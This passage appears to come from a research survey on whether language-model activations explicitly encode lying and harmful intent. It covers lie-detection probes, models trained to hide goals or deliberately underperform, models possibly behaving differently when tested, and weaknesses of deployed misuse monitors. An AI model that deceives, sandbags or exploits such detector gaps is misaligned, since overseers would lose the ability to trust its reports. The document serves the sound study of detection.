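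### Directions that transfer

If ordinary training picks the wrong direction, a better selection method might find one that works across datasets. The search in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* found a few dimensions that transfer well, but it needed labels from the second dataset. In another experiment in the paper, which did not use those labels, a language model read the training examples at both ends of each of 100 dimensions and rated how general the contrast between them seemed. Restricting the probe to the 19 highest-rated dimensions raised its AUROC on insider trading from 0.706 to 0.881, compared with 0.929 for the search with labels. On deliberate underperformance, the AUROC rose only from 0.606 to 0.662, compared with 0.832 for the search. The experiment used one small model and did not test whether that model uses these dimensions.

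Persona directions also transfer fairly well. In Llama, probes trained on one dataset had an average AUROC of 0.732 on the others, while the persona direction of Al Zami and colleagues had 0.916. The persona direction also did better than the probes in Mistral and Gemma, but worse in Qwen. But it may not be specific to deception. When the researchers left out the knowledge questions, a direction derived from flattering and blunt roles, none of which were deceptive, transferred better than the persona direction (0.936 against 0.917).

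Steering experiments support the same doubt. Adding the persona direction lowered the rate at which Llama disclosed an unfavourable fact from 0.48 to 0.20, while two random directions had no such effect. So the model uses something along this direction, but adding it also made the answers resemble the deceptive roles in manner. Adding the instruction-pair probe's direction had no clear effect. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) likewise reports that being able to detect deception does not imply being able to control it.

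*Rift* (2026) provides the most favourable evidence for a shared direction. A probe trained on English lies had an AUROC of 1.000 on lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. Probes also transferred between model families and between role-play and a bluffing game, though controls for answer length gave mixed results across families. But role-play and the bluffing game both ask the model to deceive, so a direction representing that request could also explain the transfer between them.

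### Asking the model whether it lied

Hollinsworth and colleagues designed their training data so that a probe has to detect a mismatch between what is said and what is true. Many of their 163,016 transcripts end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" Replying "yes" is honest after an accurate answer and false after an inaccurate one, and the reverse holds for "no". A probe therefore can't infer the label from the earlier answer or the final word alone.

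At test time, they usually inserted both replies and subtracted the probe's score for one from its score for the other. For a linear probe, this difference would be the same for every transcript if the activations held the earlier answer and the final word only along separate directions. An AUROC well above 0.5 therefore means that the model has combined the two.

One test used politically sensitive questions on which models developed in China often give false answers. Linear probes, averaged over several layers, had an AUROC of at least 0.98 in every model but the smallest, as did three more complex kinds of probe. However, another language model labelled the answers by whether they were false, which does not show that the model giving a false answer disbelieved it. True and false answers also differed in content, so the probes may have detected that difference instead.

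A second test controls for wording by comparing two fine-tuned models that deny having the same hidden goal, when only one of them has it. A small transformer used as a probe distinguished the false denials from the honest ones with an AUROC of 0.995. On five of eight models with hidden goals, this kind of probe scored between 0.904 and 0.997. Because the probe is not linear, these scores show that the information is present, but not that it is explicit.

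A simpler readout suggests that deception is often explicit too. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked the model whether it had answered truthfully, then compared the probabilities of "no" and "yes". Like the odds of "delighted" against "bored" in a film review, this comparison is a linear probe, and it was not trained on lies. Its median AUROC across the eight models was 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the transformer.

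Both readouts come after the question, so the model may compute the mismatch only when the question requires it, as with the object that a question asks about in a picture. These results therefore don't show that the model represented its statement as a lie while making it.

### Who decides that a model lied?

All these scores depend on labels, and it is easier to establish that a statement is false than that a model believes it is false. Cooney and colleagues give the example of a model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green. The model is lying only if it still believes otherwise, but it might have come to believe the claim or learned to repeat the sentence automatically. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models built to deceive and found little evidence that the models believed what they denied.

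They therefore trained 13 models that write the hidden belief in their reasoning and contradict it in their answer. An instruction-pair probe had a median AUROC of 0.91 on lies requested in a prompt and 0.75 on these trained lies. Factors other than training also contributed to the drop, since the same probe scored 0.68 when Cooney and colleagues used a prompt to make an ordinary model hide the user's gender.

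Testing whether activations reveal deception is circular, because to prove that a model is lying, researchers need some other way to detect what it believes. The test therefore includes only lies that another method can detect. The model's written reasoning may also fail to reflect what it computes.

The results of a detection test depend on which statements are labelled as lies, and researchers disagree about this for one of these models. The model deliberately does badly at mathematics when the question is in English. Cooney and colleagues found that it reasoned about doing so on 94% of new problems, which they take as evidence of a real belief. Hollinsworth and colleagues could barely detect its denials (AUROC 0.63), even though they kept only those whose reasoning a monitor had flagged as lying. They argue that the model may not believe it has the goal when someone merely asks about it.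 The AUROC rose to 0.93 once the conversation contained an example of the behaviour. Beliefs may well depend on context, but a researcher could use the same argument to blame almost any failed detection on a missing belief.

Labels for ordinary models have errors too. The harm-pressure datasets count a wrong answer as a lie if the model answers correctly under harmless phrasings. Cooney and colleagues estimate that roughly a third of the questions may have faulty answer keys. A model they used as a checker disagreed with the key for 34% of samples marked as lies and 13% of those marked as honest. Role-play raises a different problem, because a model in character may sincerely adopt the character's belief.

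A model may also recognise that it is being tested. It could then lie more obviously during the test than in use, so a probe's score would overstate how well the probe works. Cooney and colleagues know of no study that directly examines this for lie detectors. Testing probes on natural lies would avoid the problem, but researchers have no confirmed examples of the case that worries them most, in which a highly capable model lies strategically about its goals.

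### Which parts are explicit?

In the models tested so far, activations explicitly represent whether a simple statement is true and whether an instruction or role calls for deception. They can also explicitly represent whether a statement contradicts the model's own belief, but the best evidence for this comes from activations just after someone asks the model about it. Before the question, linear probes separate lies from honest answers within one setting but often fail in another, so the evidence does not support a general, explicit representation of lying.

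Next-token prediction may explain part of this. A deceptive role affects the wording of a whole reply, but whether a particular statement is a lie may affect few later words until a question makes it relevant.

None of the studies here shows that the aim to mislead is explicit in a model's activations. A probe could pass the existing tests by detecting the instruction, the role or the falsehood instead. Testing probes on fiction, which often causes false alarms, would help separate the aim to mislead from knowingly saying something false. Statements that are true but misleading would separate the aim from falsity, but most of these studies define lying in a way that excludes them.

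## Is harm explicit, or only the topics and words that go with it?

A request can contain the word "poison" without being about poison, and it can be about poison without being harmful. Many detectors of harmful requests misclassify one or both kinds of request. These errors could come from the model's activations or from the examples used to train the detector.

### Three requests with one dangerous word

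| Request | Dangerous word | Dangerous topic | Harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Who sang 'Poison' in 1989?" | Yes | No | No |
| "How do I keep rat poison away from my neighbour's dog?" | Yes | Yes | No |
| "How do I feed rat poison to my neighbour's dog?" | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A probe that has learned the topic would flag both questions about the dog but not the one about the song, while a probe that has learned the word would flag all three. Both probes would flag the harmful request, so both would get a perfect score on a test where every harmless request is about something like cooking.

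The two questions about the dog mention the same things and differ in what the speaker wants to do. Other harms also depend on the setting. "Can I stand beyond the railing?" is an innocent question at a running track and a dangerous one at the edge of a cliff. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, writes the correct label as

H = h(T, I, C),

where T is the text of the request, I the intent behind it and C the context, including who is asking and with what authority. A probe has access to intent and context only as far as the input reveals them.

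Earlier results suggest that harmful subject matter should be explicit, because it resembles the presence of an object. Whether a request is harmful depends on which action goes with which target, and whether a consequence is harmful depends on how several things relate, so both should be harder to read. Next-token prediction gives another reason to expect this, because a text's topic affects its words throughout, while the harmfulness of a request may affect little except the reply.

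### What detectors of malicious requests learned

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the last token's activations to separate malicious requests from ordinary instructions. On held-out requests from the same datasets, accuracy was almost always above 98%. On two other collections of malicious requests, the classifiers caught between 0% and 43%, though a better threshold might have caught more.

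Wang and colleagues tested what the classifiers had learned by having GPT-4o replace the harmful content of malicious requests but keep their structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The classifiers still called 63–92% of these harmless requests malicious. When GPT-4o also rephrased the requests, the classifiers flagged only 0–17% of them, so they had learned the typical phrasing of the malicious datasets. They had also learned trigger words, since they flagged 40–80% of harmless questions such as how to kill a Python process (a running program).

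Like the deception probes, these classifiers learned whatever separated their training examples, so the results are better evidence about the training data than about the activations. Wang and colleagues argue that the models themselves understand harm, because they classified requests with 96.5–100% accuracy when asked directly. But the requests in that test came from standard malicious and harmless collections, which a model could largely separate by topic, so the bread requests would have been a better test.

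### Same words, then same topic

XSTest, the source of the Python question, pairs harmless prompts with unsafe ones that contain the same alarming words, such as "How can I kill a person?" *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) trained linear probes on XSTest and tested them on types of prompt left out of training. The probes had an AUROC of 0.88–0.93 in four base models, compared with 0.73 for the best text-only classifier. The activations evidently contain more information than which alarming words are in the prompt.

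The probes' advantage over the text classifier shrank on OR-Bench, a collection of toxic prompts and harmless prompts that sound harmful. The probes scored 0.67–0.84 and the classifier 0.64. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 59–81% of the toxic prompts, 29–42% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful, and at most 3% of ordinary instructions. Some of these false alarms may be labelling errors, because the labels come from OR-Bench's own moderation process.

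In the main test, Schwarz held the topic constant by using 70 pairs of requests. Each pair has one request for harmful help and one for legitimate work, on the same subject and in a similar form. For example, one request might be for help adapting a malicious program for an attack, and the other for help analysing the program after an attack. Schwarz trained probes in five models to distinguish malicious requests from ordinary instructions, then applied them to the pairs without retraining.

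| Measure | Range across five models |
|---|---|
| AUROC, malicious requests against XSTest's harmless prompts | 0.996–0.999 |
| AUROC, same-topic pairs | 0.701–0.860 |
| Pairs in which the harmful request scores higher | 83–93% |
| Harmful requests flagged | 94–100% |
| Harmless partners flagged | 69–99% |

The probes usually rank the two requests in a pair correctly, but they can't separate harmful requests from harmless ones with a single threshold. We would expect this if the score depends mostly on the topic and less on the action. Suppose a pair about malware scores 10 for the harmful request and 9 for the harmless one, and a pair about wireless networks scores 7 and 6. Both pairs are in the right order, but the harmless malware request scores higher than the harmful network request, so the AUROC is 0.75. Any threshold low enough to catch both harmful requests also flags the harmless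 one about malware.

The same probes rarely flagged XSTest's harmless prompts, so alarming words alone did not trigger them. They resemble the topic probe in the example. However, they may also have rarely flagged these prompts because XSTest consists mostly of questions, while the malicious training examples are mostly commands.

Non-linear classifiers trained on the same broad data did no better overall, since they raised fewer false alarms but caught only 20–67% of the harmful requests. When Schwarz trained probes on the matched pairs instead, they could tell harmful requests from legitimate ones in all three models tested. The difference was therefore present in the models, but probes could fit the broad training data without using it. The new probes might still rely on words such as "analyse" or "authorised", which are more common in descriptions of legitimate work.

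Other results look more favourable, but they do not hold the topic constant. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) finds a linear direction for harmful intent in 12 models from only 100 labelled examples per class, and the direction also works on three other benchmarks. But different ways of extracting the activations give nearly perpendicular directions, so the probe doesn't identify one unique feature. In *LLM Safety From Within*, Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) combine features from many layers and report better results than existing detectors on unseen benchmarks, though a new benchmark can still contain familiar dangerous topics.

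In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained separate probes for 55 kinds of harm, including racial hate, employment scams and weapons. The probes' directions span a space of far fewer than 55 dimensions, so the kinds of harm share much of their representation. Testing whether the shared part represents harm or only the common features of dangerous topics would require harmful and harmless requests matched for topic and wording.

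### Misuse probes in Gemini

Google DeepMind has deployed probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Many people ask about attacks in order to prevent them, so a probe that detects only the topic would flag harmless requests. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) therefore trained their probes on both attack requests and harmless look-alikes chosen by security experts, such as a question about how a 2017 data breach worked. The table gives error rates on new data for three probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to classify the requests.

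| Detector | False alarms: look-alike requests | False alarms: look-alike conversations | Missed: short attacks | Missed: attack conversations | Missed: attacks in long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 11% | 8% | 14% | 63% | 99% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 17% | 75% | 11% | 5% | 2% |
| Selected probe | 7% | 11% | 9% | 26% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14% | 20% | 9% | 14% | 6% |

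On short requests, even the plain linear probe caught 86% of attacks and let through 89% of harmless look-alikes. This is good evidence that harm is at least partly explicit when the training data include harmless requests on the same topic. However, the attacks and look-alikes may still differ in form, since look-alikes often ask for an explanation or a code review.

The plain probe fails on long prompts because it averages over all tokens. These prompts have a mean length of more than 900,000 tokens, so a 1,000-token attack makes up about 0.1% of the tokens being averaged. In the driving scenes, averaging over the whole picture diluted the signal from the distant pedestrian in the same way.

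A probe that uses the highest running average instead finds nearly all the attacks, but it also flags 75% of harmless conversations about security. It flags only 14% of ordinary coding prompts that are far longer, so length alone cannot explain these false alarms. A few sentences about attacks seem to be enough to trigger the probe, even when the rest of the conversation makes it clear that they are harmless.

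The selected probe passes each token's activations through a small neural network, then computes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest. Because this readout is not linear, its results don't show that the information is explicit. Kramár and colleagues reduce the error further by having Gemini 2.5 Flash handle the 8% of cases where the probe's output is least certain, although the uncertainty in this comparison is large.

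No detector was best under every change in the data. Training on long prompts also worked but took 22 times the resources, so the choice of probe mattered for practical reasons too.

### Harmfulness and refusal

A chat model refuses many harmful requests, so a probe for harm might only detect that the model is about to refuse. To separate harm from refusal, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, collected harmful requests that the model refused and harmless ones it accepted, as well as mistakes, where it accepted a harmful request or refused a harmless one. They compared activations at the last token of the request and the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that end the user's turn.

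At the end of the request, the activations grouped by harmfulness. Harmful requests that the model would later accept lay closer to other harmful requests than to harmless ones. At the end of the prompt, the activations grouped by whether the model was about to accept or refuse, so those same requests lay closer to other requests it accepted. In Llama 2, the directions for harmfulness and refusal had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

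Steering a model along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes it refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone cannot show what each direction represents. Zhao and colleagues therefore described a request, such as making a cake, and asked the model whether the request could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the possible answers. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No", which suggests that this direction does not make the model represent the request as harmful.

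The model therefore uses the harmfulness direction when it judges harm, and this direction differs from the refusal direction. But a direction for dangerous topics could have the same effect, because a cake with something dangerous added to it could well cause harm. The harmless requests that the model refused are better evidence that the direction represents more than topic. Models often refuse such requests because they sound dangerous, yet the activations at the end of these requests were closer to those of other harmless requests than to those of harmful ones. Zhao and colleagues also found that the harmfulness direction varies more between categories of risk than the refusal direction does, which suggests that it still contains some information about the topic.

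A detector based on these activations identified 75% of one set of harmful requests that Qwen2 had failed to refuse. Llama Guard 3, a model trained to detect unsafe content, identified 17.8%.

### What safety training adds

Chat training strongly favors distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, because the distinction determines whether the reply starts with help or a refusal. If next-token prediction taught a model only the topic of a request, probes for harm should work much better in chat models than in base models, which have not had chat training.

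Probes separate safe from unsafe prompts almost as well in base models as in chat models. On XSTest, Tsatsos trained separate probes on each base model and on the chat model built from it. The AUROC was 0.88–0.93 for the base models and 0.90–0.95 for the chat models. Probes from the base models also worked in the chat models without retraining, although the direction of the average difference between safe and unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 34°. Any part of such a rotation that is perpendicular to a probe's direction does not affect the probe.

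Wang and colleagues' detectors also failed about equally in both kinds of model, catching 33–47% of unfamiliar malicious requests in base models and 34–43% in chat models. On a question other than harm, *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) reports that a probe on two base models identifies with 0.99 accuracy whether a speaker wants a blunt evaluation or recognition, even when word counts can't be used to predict this.

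So next-token prediction seems to produce most of what these probes detect, and later training seems mainly to connect it to refusal. Consistent with this, Zhao and colleagues found that removing the markers after the request makes a chat model refuse harmful requests much less often, and that fine-tuning a model to accept such requests barely changes how its activations encode their harmfulness. But recent base models were probably trained on text that includes chatbot conversations with refusals, so comparing them with chat models doesn't fully isolate the effect of later training. None of these studies compared base and chat models on pairs of requests about the same topic, where safety training might matter more.

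### Harmless apart, harmful together

Captioned pictures can test whether a model recognises harm that neither the picture nor the caption contains on its own. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (Saha, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) introduces MuPHI, a set of 1,630 captioned pictures. One shows banknotes coming out of a small machine, with the caption "look like a million bucks". The picture and the idiom are each harmless, but together they suggest counterfeiting. Many of the harmful items are paired with a harmless one that has the same picture but a different caption.

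Six open models had macro-F1 scores between 46 and 67, where guessing gives 50. (Macro-F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, averaged over the two classes.) GPT-5.5 scored 81. When Saha and colleagues told the models to describe the picture and the caption before relating them, the open models' scores rose to 63–76, so part of the problem is that these models don't connect the picture and the caption unless instructed to.

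The models' explanations also suggest that the difficulty lies in combining the picture with the words. Another language model judged that the open models described the picture and the words adequately in at least 87.5% of cases, but correctly explained why the combination was harmful in only 52–76%. Training on labels did not reliably teach models how the two combine to become harmful. One detector trained on memes about a single subject scored 81 on new memes from the same collection, but 47–50 on two other collections.

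*Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) looks for where the connection fails inside a model, using pairs of inputs that differ as little as possible. In 57 pairs, the picture stays the same and one word of the question changes, such as "behind" the railing at a cliff edge becoming "beyond" it. In 60 pairs, the question stays the same and a small part of the picture changes, such as a traffic light turning red. The model is asked whether the picture and question together are safe.

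Three models correctly judged both pictures in only 15 to 28 of 60 pairs, though they could correctly describe the changed detail in both pictures in 48 to 51 pairs. They judged 78 unsafe pictures safe, but had detected the hazard in 61 of them. This resembles the counting errors in which a model has the right number but doesn't use it, except that here the model still has to work out how the detail bears on the question.

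When the models did judge correctly, the verdict lay along a single direction at the last token. A direction calculated from picture pairs changed the verdicts on text pairs, and one calculated from text pairs changed the verdicts on picture pairs. Removing the verdict direction erased most of the difference between safe and unsafe verdicts. Removing the direction that the output layer uses to choose between "Yes" and "No" did not have this effect, so the verdict direction encodes more than the choice of answer. The verdict direction also worked on a separate benchmark.

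This contradicts the simplest version of the hypothesis. Models can represent harm explicitly even when it depends on a relation, and they use that representation. But the instruction asks for a safety verdict, so the model may compute one only because it was asked to, as seems to happen when someone asks a model whether it lied.

Evidence from models that receive no such instruction is weaker and less favourable. *Security Tensors as a Cross-Modal Bridge* (2025) finds that the middle layers of Llama-3.2-11B-Vision distinguish malicious from ordinary text but show no clear difference between ordinary queries and queries with harmful pictures. However, it compares the overall similarity of activations, which could miss a small component. *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (2026) studies violations of privacy. For example, Steve may tell a trusted friend a secret, but it is a breach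 if the friend passes it on. The paper finds that models separately encode the type of information, the recipient and the terms on which someone shares it. Whether sharing is a breach depends on the combination of these, so a model could encode each one without encoding the breach.

Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues found that when models saw a hazard but did not judge it unsafe, information about the hazard had not passed from the picture to the text after it, and the last token had moved too little along the verdict direction. They strengthened the attention from that text to the parts of the picture that pushed most towards "unsafe". This corrected 32 of 59 missed hazards, while the best of four other methods corrected 18.
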